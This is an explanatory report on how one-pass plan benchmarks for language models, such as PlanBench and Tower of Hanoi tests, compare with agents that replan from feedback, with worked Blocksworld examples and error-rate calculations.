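# One-pass plan tests and agents that replan from feedback

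## Plans, policies and feedback

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the world and a goal, and looks for a fixed sequence of actions, called a plan, that reaches the goal. In recent years researchers have also given planning problems to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to find out how well they reason about actions. They often use a one-pass plan test, in which the model writes a complete plan in a single answer and a program checks it. If any step is wrong, the whole plan counts as a failure.

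A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with something it can act on, such as a web browser, a code repository or a robot arm. It takes an action, receives a report of what happened (feedback), and uses it to choose the next action. A model that writes poor plans may therefore still finish many tasks as an agent, if it notices its errors and can repair them. How much one-pass tests underestimate agents for this reason has to be measured, but planning and control theory set out the conditions under which feedback can help long before anyone tested language models.

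### States, actions and goals

A planning problem consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) represents each action as a precondition, a delete list of facts to remove from the description of the world, and an add list of facts to insert into it.

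The standard example is Blocksworld, a table with some blocks and a hand that moves them. *LASP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models in planning, gives the rules. The hand moves one block at a time, and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. "Pick-up" takes a block off the table and "put-down" places it there, while "unstack" takes a block off another block and "stack" places it on one. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear and on the table. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and none of those three conditions is still true.

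Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The standard language for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the starting facts and the goal. Because PDDL states all of this explicitly, a program called a validator can step through a plan and check whether each action is allowed and whether the goal holds at the end.

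### Plans and policies

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and a policy is a rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed so far. LaValle (2020), in *Defining a plan*, treats a fixed sequence as a special case of such a rule, in which the action can depend on the step alone because future states are predictable.

Three blocks and a hand have 22 possible states, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with the hand holding a block, so a policy for the tower is a table of 22 lines. One line would tell the hand to pick up B if it is empty and all three blocks are on the table. A language-model agent has no such table and often cannot see the whole state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the agent's policy as a map from the history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability for each possible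 next action.

Control theory calls the two ways of acting open-loop and closed-loop control. Atanasov's robotics course lecture *Markov Decision Processes* defines open-loop control as choosing all the actions at the start, based on the starting state, and not changing them later. In closed-loop control, the controller waits until each action is due and chooses it as a function of the current state.

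Suppose the hand slips at step 4 and B lands on the table beside C. An open-loop executor still carries out steps 5 and 6, which remain possible because A and B are clear. The run ends with no error message but the wrong result, with A on B and C standing alone. A closed-loop agent looks at the table after the slip and finds three separate blocks and an empty hand. This is the same state as after step 2, so it picks up B again and finishes the tower in eight actions instead of six.

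An agent can work closed-loop without computing a full policy in advance. It can make an ordinary plan, carry out the first action or the first few (the number is its control horizon), observe the result and plan again from there. This replanning is itself a policy, because it maps observations to actions, but it takes much less computation to find than a full policy. Atanasov calculates that a small problem with 10 states, 10 possible actions and 4 steps has 10,000 fixed action sequences to search, compared with 10^31 closed-loop strategies.

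### What feedback is worth

Feedback does not always help. The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231*, a 2015 course on dynamic programming, state the central result: "In deterministic problems open loop is as good as closed loop".

If the next state is a known function of the present state and the action, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), and the planner knows the starting state x_0, then the best plan is exactly as good as the best policy. The best policy gives an action for x_0, f then gives x_1, the policy gives an action for x_1, and so on to the end. These actions, in order, form a plan that passes through the same states, so the best plan is at least as good as the best policy. It cannot be better, because a plan is a policy that disregards the state. In the block example, anyone can follow the 22-line table from the starting state with pencil and paper, and a good table yields the six-step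 plan.

The result holds if the world is deterministic and the planner knows the starting state and the function f and makes no mistakes in the calculation. Feedback helps only when at least one of these conditions fails.

The textbook case is chance, which both courses illustrate with a two-game chess match against a stronger opponent. Before each game the player chooses a style. In Atanasov's numbers, timid play draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses, while bold play wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. If the match is level after two games, play continues until somebody wins a game, and only bold play makes sense there. A player who must fix both styles beforehand wins the match with probability 0.43 at best. If the player instead opens boldly, then plays timidly if ahead and boldly if behind, Atanasov's formula gives about 0.54 (the slide prints 0.5), so the weaker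 player wins the match more often than not. This policy and the fixed plan "bold, then timid" choose the same style after a win, so the whole gain comes from matches that begin with a loss, which the policy can still win and the fixed plan cannot.

Missing information has a similar effect even when nothing is random. Suppose the planner knows only that C sits on either A or B. A fixed plan has to begin by unstacking C from one of them, and that action is impossible if C is on the other. An agent that looks at the table first can choose the right action. A planner can treat an unknown fact like a random event by giving each possibility a probability, but an agent can often find out the fact before acting, whereas it cannot see the result of a coin toss that has not happened yet.

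The planner's own mistakes are another matter, because the theorem compares the best plan with the best policy, and a language model need not produce either. Suppose the model writes a plan that puts A on B straight after step 2. The next action, picking up B, is then impossible, since A is on top of it. A validator rejects the plan, and in a one-pass test that is the end of it. An agent that receives the message "B is not clear" can take A off again, put it down and carry on from step 3, and it reaches the goal after ten successful actions and one refused one. No chance came into it, and nothing was hidden. (Blocksworld is a forgiving place in this respect. Other tasks contain dead ends, states from which the goal is out of reach, and a message that arrives there arrives too late.)

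In *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications*, Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025) had three fairly small models, which take images as well as text, plan how a robot arm should move objects to set places. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the arm moved it. The open-loop and closed-loop versions started from the same first plan, but the closed-loop version could make one new plan, in effect only after an action had failed. It got all the objects into place more often in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 21.7% on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 7 of them. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage in these static scenes largely to faults in the models' own plans. The tasks also had rules about the order of moves, and replanning brought no clear improvement in following them. The closed-loop version did better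 in one combination and worse in three, with none of these differences statistically significant. Most ordering errors remained because the single chance to replan was usually used to correct a misplaced object.

One-pass tests on language models mostly expose this last weakness. Li and colleagues report that PlanBench, a widely used benchmark, began with 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 about moving packages by truck and plane. Problems of this type involve no chance and come with a full description, so a perfect planner would pass every one without feedback. When a model fails, the fault is therefore its own, as critics rightly conclude. The score does not measure how many of its errors the model would have repaired after seeing their consequences. It also does not cover the chance events and hidden facts that agents meet in use, which cause trouble even for a perfect planner. A one-pass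 score could therefore overestimate or underestimate what an agent achieves.

### Shakey's execution monitor

Work on a robot led researchers early on to separate making a plan from carrying it out. *Shakey the Robot* dates the project at the Stanford Research Institute from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a push bar, a television camera, and a radio link to a computer. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, supervised their execution. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) explained that supervision was needed because actions may not achieve what the planner intended, sensors may give false data, and mechanical tolerances introduce errors.

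For every step of a plan, PLANEX stored a "kernel", the set of facts that must hold at that point for the remaining steps to work. After each action it checked the kernels in reverse order, beginning with the goal. If the goal held, it stopped. Otherwise it carried out the latest step whose kernel was true. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan. After the slip in the block example, PLANEX would find the kernels for the goal and for steps 6, 5 and 4 false and the kernel for step 3 true, so the hand would pick up B again.

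Fikes worked through a longer scenario on paper. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its map puts one box in the wrong place, omits another, and marks a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, adds it to the map and tries the same action again by another route. It then discovers that two of the three boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX skips the push meant to bring them together. At the closed door, no kernel is still true. STRIPS makes a new plan that leads through a third room, and PLANEX then returns to the last step of the original plan.

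All of these troubles come from missing information, but Fikes and colleagues noticed in 1972 that the monitor also corrected "certain blunders made by STRIPS". The planner sometimes produced an action followed by its exact reverse, and PLANEX skipped both because together they left the state unchanged. This is an early case of feedback making up for the planner's own faults, though a mild one, since the plan would have worked anyway.

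They also considered making a whole new plan after every action, but dismissed this as "too costly". In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) was still working on better monitoring and replanning for a later planner, with a mobile robot as the motivating example. Language models have made frequent replanning more practical. According to Wang and colleagues, replanning after every action is now one of the two usual ways to run a language model as a robot's planner; the other is to replan only when an action fails.

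### Underestimate relative to what?

Let p be the share of tasks for which a model writes a valid plan in one pass, and q the share that an agent built on the same model completes. The test underestimates the agent if q is larger than p. But q depends on the agent, the feedback and the budget as well as the model, so it is undefined until all of them are specified.

The agent may be the model alone in a loop, or the model combined with a memory, a search procedure or a conventional planning program that does part of the planning. Feedback may be a single word ("invalid"), a message that names the unmet precondition, or a full description of the new state. The more it contains, the less the model has to work out. Li and colleagues list eight attributes in which agents' environments differ, including feedback, how much of the state the agent can observe, and how much chance affects outcomes.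 A gain measured in one environment therefore may not carry over to another.

The budget is the number of actions, model calls or words of reasoning that the agent may spend. An agent with ten calls has ten chances to the one-pass planner's one, so some of its advantage might also appear with resampling, in which the model writes ten fresh plans without feedback on any of them. The limit on actions also affects which agents succeed. With a limit of six, the agent whose hand slipped at step 4 fails, as the fixed plan does. With a limit of eight, that agent succeeds, but the agent that put A on B too early still fails.

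## How one-pass plan tests work and what models score on them

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for one-pass plan tests of language models. It uses the kinds of problem found in the International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. These problems are written in PDDL, so software can generate new ones and check any answer without a human judge.

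### From problem to score

A Blocksworld test runs in five steps:

1. A generator produces a random problem with a starting state and a goal, and a conventional planning program, Fast Downward, finds a reference plan.
2. A translator puts the problem into English. It has a template for each kind of fact, such as "the blue block is on top of the orange block".
3. The model receives the rules, one solved example and the new problem. It answers with a plan, one action per line.
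4. The translator turns each line back into PDDL, so that "put down the yellow block" becomes (put-down yellow). If it cannot extract a plan from the answer, the answer counts as wrong.
5. A validator called VAL checks the plan.

The plan scores 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise. It does not have to match the reference plan or be the shortest. In one published example, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one, which takes four actions. GPT-4's six-action plan unnecessarily moved the red block to the table first, but still counted as a success.

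### An error at step 9 of 10

Suppose there are five blocks. E sits on A, while A, B, C and D stand on the table. The goal is a single tower with A at the top, then B, C, D and E. The shortest plan has ten actions:

1. Unstack E from A.
2. Put down E.
3. Pick up D.
4. Stack D on E.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on D.
7. Pick up B.
8. Stack B on C.
9. Pick up A.
10. Stack A on B.

A model writes all of this correctly except for step 9, where it puts "unstack A from E", reversing which of the two blocks was on top at the start. The validator accepts the first eight actions, finds that A is not on E, and rejects the plan. The plan scores 0, although at that point four of the five blocks are in their final positions, A is clear, the hand is empty, and the goal is two actions away.

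Another model begins with "pick up A", which is impossible because E is on top of A. A third answers with a recipe for soup. Both also score 0, so an average over hundreds of problems does not distinguish between the three models. The difference is large for an agent, because the first model would only have to replace one action after it was refused, while the third has no plan to repair.

Partial credit would not entirely solve this. A test could count the allowed actions before the first error, which would give the first model 8 out of 10. But a plan that picks up D and puts it down four times also contains eight allowed actions, and it makes no progress toward the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues left measures of partial correctness to future work.

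They did, however, check GPT-4's failed plans against more lenient rules. Under the most lenient version, every action is possible at any time, and actions only add facts to the state, never remove them. A plan fails only if part of the goal is missing at the start and no action in the plan achieves it. The plan with the wrong step 9 passes under these rules because its last action still puts A on B. GPT-4 still failed on many problems, so a good share of its invalid plans needed more than one correction to work.

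### Scores up to 2024

In 2023 GPT-4 solved 206 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34.3%. An older model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%. The results from this period are now out of date, but they led to the widespread view that language models cannot plan.

PlanBench's "replanning" task is also a one-pass test. The software carries out part of a correct plan until the hand holds a block, then places that block on another and reports the change. The model writes a new plan from there in a single answer. GPT-4 solved 48.1% of these problems, compared with 34.3% of ordinary ones. The difference is weak evidence about feedback because the starting states differ and the model had no error of its own to correct.

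The most influential finding came from "Mystery Blocksworld", which disguises the names of actions and conditions. For example, picking up a block becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rules and solutions stay the same, and a planning program handles both versions identically because it treats names only as labels. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the words. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its performance on ordinary Blocksworld was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning.

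Newer models of the same type improved only on the ordinary problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared ten of them. Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on the ordinary problems, at 62.6%, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary from the strange words back to the familiar ones raised its score on the disguised problems only to 10%.

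The same paper contains the first results for o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random names. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions, it solved 23.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54.

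The improvement was expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems with o1-preview compared with $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on planning and scheduling problems, also found large gains at a steep cost, still with no guarantee that an answer is correct.

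### Frontier results from 2025 and 2026

A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, 360 in total. Their Blocksworld problems go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 actions, compared with five blocks and 16 actions in PlanBench. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but could not use tools. VAL checked the plans.

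Of the 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Corrêa and colleagues added in a 2026 revision, solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, with half an hour per problem, solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred actions, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

Disguised names still lowered the scores, though far less than before:

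| Model | Test | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench Blocksworld | 34.3% | 4.3% (words), 2% (random) |
| o1-preview | PlanBench Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% (words), 37.3% (random) |
| GPT-5 | Eight competition domains | 56.9% | 42.2% (random) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight competition domains | 68.1% | 64.2% (random) |

(The percentages cannot be compared across the two tests, because the competition problems are much harder.)

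Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure. For example, it identified the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with every name replaced. Recognition brought no obvious advantage, since the model lost seven problems in each group, the four domains it recognised and the four it never did.

Other models still depend heavily on names. In October 2026, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi replaced the names in Blocksworld a few at a time (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*). The language model they tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with the usual names, but only 40.0% of the time with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

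Researchers disagree about what a disguised test measures. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives objects random names, to make it harder to recall a published plan, but keeps action names meaningful. It argues that disguising the actions would test symbol manipulation, while the claims at issue are about planning in natural language. The appropriate version depends on how the score will be used. Agents usually work with tools that have meaningful names, so a score on a disguised test probably understates how well they plan in practice. The disguised version is more informative about whether a model can work from stated rules alone in an unfamiliar domain.

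The original PlanBench Blocksworld set has been close to solved since 2024. Among the competition domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where a worker collects tools to tighten nuts, and 44 of 45 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches. Both consist largely of repeated patterns of actions. It solved 34 of 45 in the large Blocksworld set, but only 16 in Rovers and 15 in Sokoban. Rovers and Sokoban are also hard for conventional planners, though the best of those solved 34 and 22. Stronger models have come out since, so fewer problems may remain unsolved.

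### Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute in June 2025 concerned puzzles with simple rules but very long solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be increased one step at a time. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

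The models wrote out the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each move. Any legal solution counted, even one longer than necessary. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model for every puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at around eight disks, and above that their accuracy dropped to almost zero, which Shojaee and colleagues describe as a complete collapse.

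The models did no better when the prompt included the solution algorithm, even though they then only had to follow it. Close to the point of collapse, they also wrote out less reasoning instead of more and left most of their token allowance unused.

On the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error only around move 100, but under all-or-nothing scoring its list earns the same zero as one that is wrong from the start. The model also can't look at the pegs while writing the list, whereas it could in a step-by-step version of the puzzle.

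Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design had caused much of the collapse. His main points concern the length of the answers and a different puzzle, River Crossing.

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens can hold a full solution for no more than 12 or 13 disks. He also cites a replication in which a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A checker given only an incomplete list of moves cannot tell whether the model was unable to continue or chose to stop.

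The token limit cannot explain the collapse at eight to ten disks, however. By Lawsen's own estimate, the 1,023 moves for ten disks need roughly 10,000 tokens. In his revised text, he concedes that most models fail well before the limit and suggests that they end their answers early without being cut off. Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but not those in which a model gets move 100 wrong.

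In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Lawsen points out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, confirms this and tests only solvable cases. The zeros on the unsolvable cases therefore don't measure the models' ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves, so the unsolvable cases did not cause the collapse on this puzzle.

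Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The test suggests that the models knew the method and that the difficulty lies in carrying it out step by step for hundreds of moves, but the recursive program is a textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it. Writing the program is enough for an agent that can run it, but a model that has to give every action in its answer must still list the moves.

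Later work mostly supports the view that models fail in execution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked for only the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, with the disk labels shuffled to exclude memorised solutions. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew, following a curve that an accumulation of small random errors would produce. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that performance broke down on several puzzles as they got larger, though Tower of Hanoi was among the puzzles where it held up longest. Writing out more working did not reliably help with the hardest cases.

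### Good predictions and failed plans

A model might fail at planning because it does not understand what its actions do. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tests this understanding separately from planning. The test is set in a grid of rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. The model gets a text with all the rules and the position of every object, and nothing is hidden or random.

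In the "Predict" task the model receives a sequence of actions and states where the agent ends up and which way it faces. In the "Plan" task it has to write the sequence itself, to bring the agent next to a given object. The three strongest of seven models, Kimi-K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made between 90.7% and 98.0% of their predictions correctly. Their plans worked 70.9% to 77.2% of the time, and the length of the required route made most of the difference:

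| Model | Correct predictions, 26 or more actions | Valid plans, up to 10 actions | Valid plans, 21–30 actions | Valid plans, over 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 88.2% | 59.6% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 99.7% | 48.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 98.3% | 45.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 61.4% | 8.2% | 6.1% |

The comparison has some weaknesses. The two tasks used different levels, and on an open path the model can work out the final position without looking at the map. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and Malek and colleagues note that with more reasoning, longer plans might still work. But the strongest models predicted well even on levels with several rooms and locked doors, so misunderstanding the rules is unlikely to explain most of their failed plans.

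The written working of the two Claude models suggests a better explanation. They draw an L-shaped route to the target, check the list of objects for obstacles, shift the route by a row or column if they find one, and submit the first route that seems clear. The routes are short when this works. It can fail on a large, crowded grid, where there may be no clear L-shaped route, and on levels that require a detour that starts in the wrong direction.

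A failed plan here does not always mean the model cannot solve the problem. When Kimi-K2.5 had three independent attempts at each level, at least one plan worked 95.0% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a single attempt.

A third task, "Decompose", is closest to an agent's situation. The model breaks a mission into subgoals, such as opening a certain door or picking up a certain key, and a conventional program called OmniBot turns them into actions. The seven models succeeded on 36% to 72% of missions when OmniBot followed their lists exactly, and on 76% to 89% when it could add missing subgoals along the way. On missions that needed ten or more subgoals, every model scored 0% without these additions and between 53% and 72% with them.

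The long lists mostly failed because they omitted steps. GPT-5.4, for example, included the red door that the mission mentioned but left out the other doors on the way. An executor that notices a closed door can add the missing step, so a plan that a one-pass test rejects may still contain most of a solution. But OmniBot, an expert program that can solve every level without help, made the repairs. The experiment shows that many of the errors were repairable, but it doesn't show whether the models could have repaired them.

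### Search inside a single answer

A "one-pass" test isn't strictly one pass for a reasoning model, which can draft a plan, work out the state after each action, and go back to fix an impossible step before submitting. The model still gets no outside feedback, and the validator checks only the final plan.

In the five-block example, a model might write "unstack A from E" in its working, list where all the blocks are by then, and change the step to "pick up A" because the list has A on the table. An agent would make the same correction after a refused action, but it would be using information from the world. In the notation used earlier, the world produces the next state as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k). The model has only its own version of the rules, f̂, and its own record of the state, so it computes x̂_{k+1} = f̂(x̂_k, u_k).

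In a deterministic problem with a complete description, these predictions are as useful as observations as long as they are correct. Once one of them is wrong, the model checks all later actions against the wrong state. If it has recorded that A is on E, it will approve the faulty step 9 every time it checks, whereas a real refusal would have exposed the mistake.

Older models were poor at this kind of checking. In PlanBench, GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of a sequence of actions in 31.8% of cases. In 58.6% of cases, it correctly judged whether a plan was valid and, if it was not, explained why. A model that cannot predict what its own plan will do gains little from rechecking it. Recent models' prediction rates above 90% in the grid world suggest that this obstacle is much smaller for them, although the grid world and Blocksworld are too different for an exact comparison.

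Direct evidence shows that reasoning models search in this way. On puzzles of medium difficulty, Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly wrote wrong solutions first and reached correct ones later in its working. On the hardest puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions and often stuck to an early wrong one. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) attributes much of o1-preview's improvement to self-evaluation, which helped it keep track of the state and obey the rules, but less reliably as problems grew more complex. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more working on disguised problems than on plain ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues interpret this as extra effort to make up for the missing meaning of the names.

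Models may also contain information that they do not use in a direct answer. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a fairly small language model on valid plans. A simple classifier could distinguish allowed from forbidden actions using the model's internal activity, even in versions whose output probabilities separated them poorly. Additional working before the answer might help models use this information, but the experiment did not test this.

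The one-pass score p of a reasoning model therefore already includes some of the benefit of correcting errors, which should narrow the gap between p and the agent's success rate q on problems like Blocksworld. It also makes comparisons harder, because if an agent receives real feedback and writes new reasoning after every action, its advantage over a single answer may come from the feedback or from the extra reasoning. But the model can't work out by reasoning alone that the hand has slipped, or which block C is on if the description leaves it out.

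## Why correctable errors cost less than uncorrected ones

A short calculation shows how much being able to repair errors matters on long tasks, and experiments with language models show where the calculation's assumptions fail.

### When every error is fatal

Suppose a task takes n steps and the model gets each step wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, the whole plan is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 5% and n = 50, that probability is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%.

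Under the formula, longer tasks are less likely to succeed, but small improvements in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). That is about 14 steps for a model with 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps with 99% and 693 steps with 99.9%. They point out that this result assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate.

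### When some errors can be corrected

Now suppose the agent sees the result of each action. It advances one step toward the goal with probability g, slips back one step with probability b, or reaches a dead end with probability d, where g + b + d = 1. The hand slipped back in this way when it dropped block B on the way to block C.

Let r be the probability that the agent ever gets one step closer to the goal than it is now, with no limit on the number of actions. It may advance immediately, with probability g. If it slips back instead, it has to gain two steps, one after the other, and it gains each of them with probability r. After a dead end it never advances. Therefore

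r = g + b·r²

and solving for r gives

r = (1 − √(1 − 4gb)) / (2b).

(The equation also has a larger solution, but it grows without limit as b approaches zero, whereas r should approach g.) An agent that starts n steps from the goal has to gain a step n times, so it succeeds with probability r^n. If b is zero, r equals g and the probability is g^n, as for one-pass plans.

The table applies this to a 50-step task with g = 95%, so the agent makes an error in 5% of its actions in every row. The rows differ only in the share of errors that are fatal. The last column shows the success rate of an agent that makes the same fatal errors but no others.

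| Share of errors that are fatal | b | d | r | Success | Success without the repairable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 5% | 0.9500 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Half | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.9737 | 26% | 28% |
| One in ten | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.9945 | 76% | 78% |
| None | 5% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so being able to repair an error helps nearly as much as not making it. A repairable error does harm only by lengthening the route, which gives the agent a few more chances to hit a dead end. When dead ends are rare, r is approximately 1 − d/(1 − 2b). With b at 4.5%, the slips raise the risk per step by only about a tenth.

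The rate of unrecoverable errors therefore matters more than the overall error rate. Over 50 steps, an agent that errs in 20% of its actions but can recover from 99% of those errors succeeds 85% of the time. An agent that errs in only 2% of its actions but can never recover succeeds 36% of the time. A one-pass test would reverse the ranking, because the second agent would still score 36% while the first would write a correct plan about once in 70,000 attempts.

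The value of d is zero in Blocksworld, where the hand can undo any move, and higher in tasks where an action can delete the only copy of a file.

### Limits on the number of actions

These results assume that the agent can continue for as long as it likes. In practice it has a budget, and each slip uses two actions, one to make the mistake and one to repair it. (A refused action that leaves the world unchanged uses only one.)

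Without dead ends, a task of n steps takes n/(g − b) actions on average, where g is the chance that an action moves the task one step forward and b is the chance that it moves the task one step back. With g = 95% and b = 5%, a 50-step task takes about 56 actions. If the limit is 50 actions, the agent can't make any errors, so the success rate falls back to 7.7%. Raising the limit to 60 allows up to five errors and increases the success rate to 92%.

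The limit matters much more when g is close to b. With g = 55% and b = 45%, the agent is still certain to reach the goal eventually, but it needs 500 actions on average. It succeeds about 59% of the time with a limit of 500, and about once in 29,000 attempts with a limit of 100.

When g and b are equal, success is still certain, but the average number of actions is infinite. *On reaching head-to-tail ratios for balanced and unbalanced coins* (2002) gives the equivalent result for a fair coin. The coin is certain to show equal numbers of heads and tails at some point, but the average number of flips needed is infinite.

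If b exceeds g, the agent may never reach the goal, even with unlimited time. In *Generating functions*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, Samy T. shows that the probability of ever getting one step ahead is g/b in this case and 1 otherwise. With g = 49% and b = 51%, an agent 50 steps from the goal has only a 13.5% chance of ever reaching it. This assumes that the agent can slip back past its starting point, for example by damaging something that was in order. If it can't, it will eventually reach the goal, but the wait grows exponentially with the length of the task.

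Larger setbacks use up the budget faster. If every error in the 95% case set the agent back ten steps instead of one, the average gain per action would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 steps, and the 50-step task would take about 111 actions.

### Errors the agent does not notice

An agent can repair only the errors it notices. If all its errors are repairable but it misses one in ten, its success rate in the table is 76% instead of 100%, the same as if those missed errors had been dead ends. The effective value of d therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

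A wrong action is hardest to notice when it looks harmless at first. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this problem. The model must find a route through a network of points while seeing only the exits from its current position. A wrong turn may become apparent several moves later, at a dead end or a point marked as a failure. The model can then return to any earlier point, so the error is recoverable in this report's sense.

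A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved none of these problems with reasoning switched off and 0.2% with it switched on. It never used the option to go back. Training on correct routes alone raised its success rate to 3.8%, while training that also included failed routes, each labelled with the point to return to, raised it to 76.5%.

Before training, a larger but still small model backtracked an average of 114 times per Blocksworld problem and solved none. It solved 29% of the problems after training on correct plans and 50% after training that included failed plans. An undo option evidently helps little if a model does not know when to use it or how far back to go.

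These results come from small models and tasks with an exact checker. Larger reasoning models already revisit earlier steps in their written work, so they may need less of this training.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The calculation also assumes that an agent is no more likely to make an error after it has made some. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

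To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They measured its accuracy at turn 100, counting a correct addition to a wrong total as correct. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell for both these models and smaller ones.

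Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. In the calculation above, each mistake would lower g and raise b, so an agent that started with a comfortable margin could lose it.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains these models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the record leaves out the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts fresh each turn.

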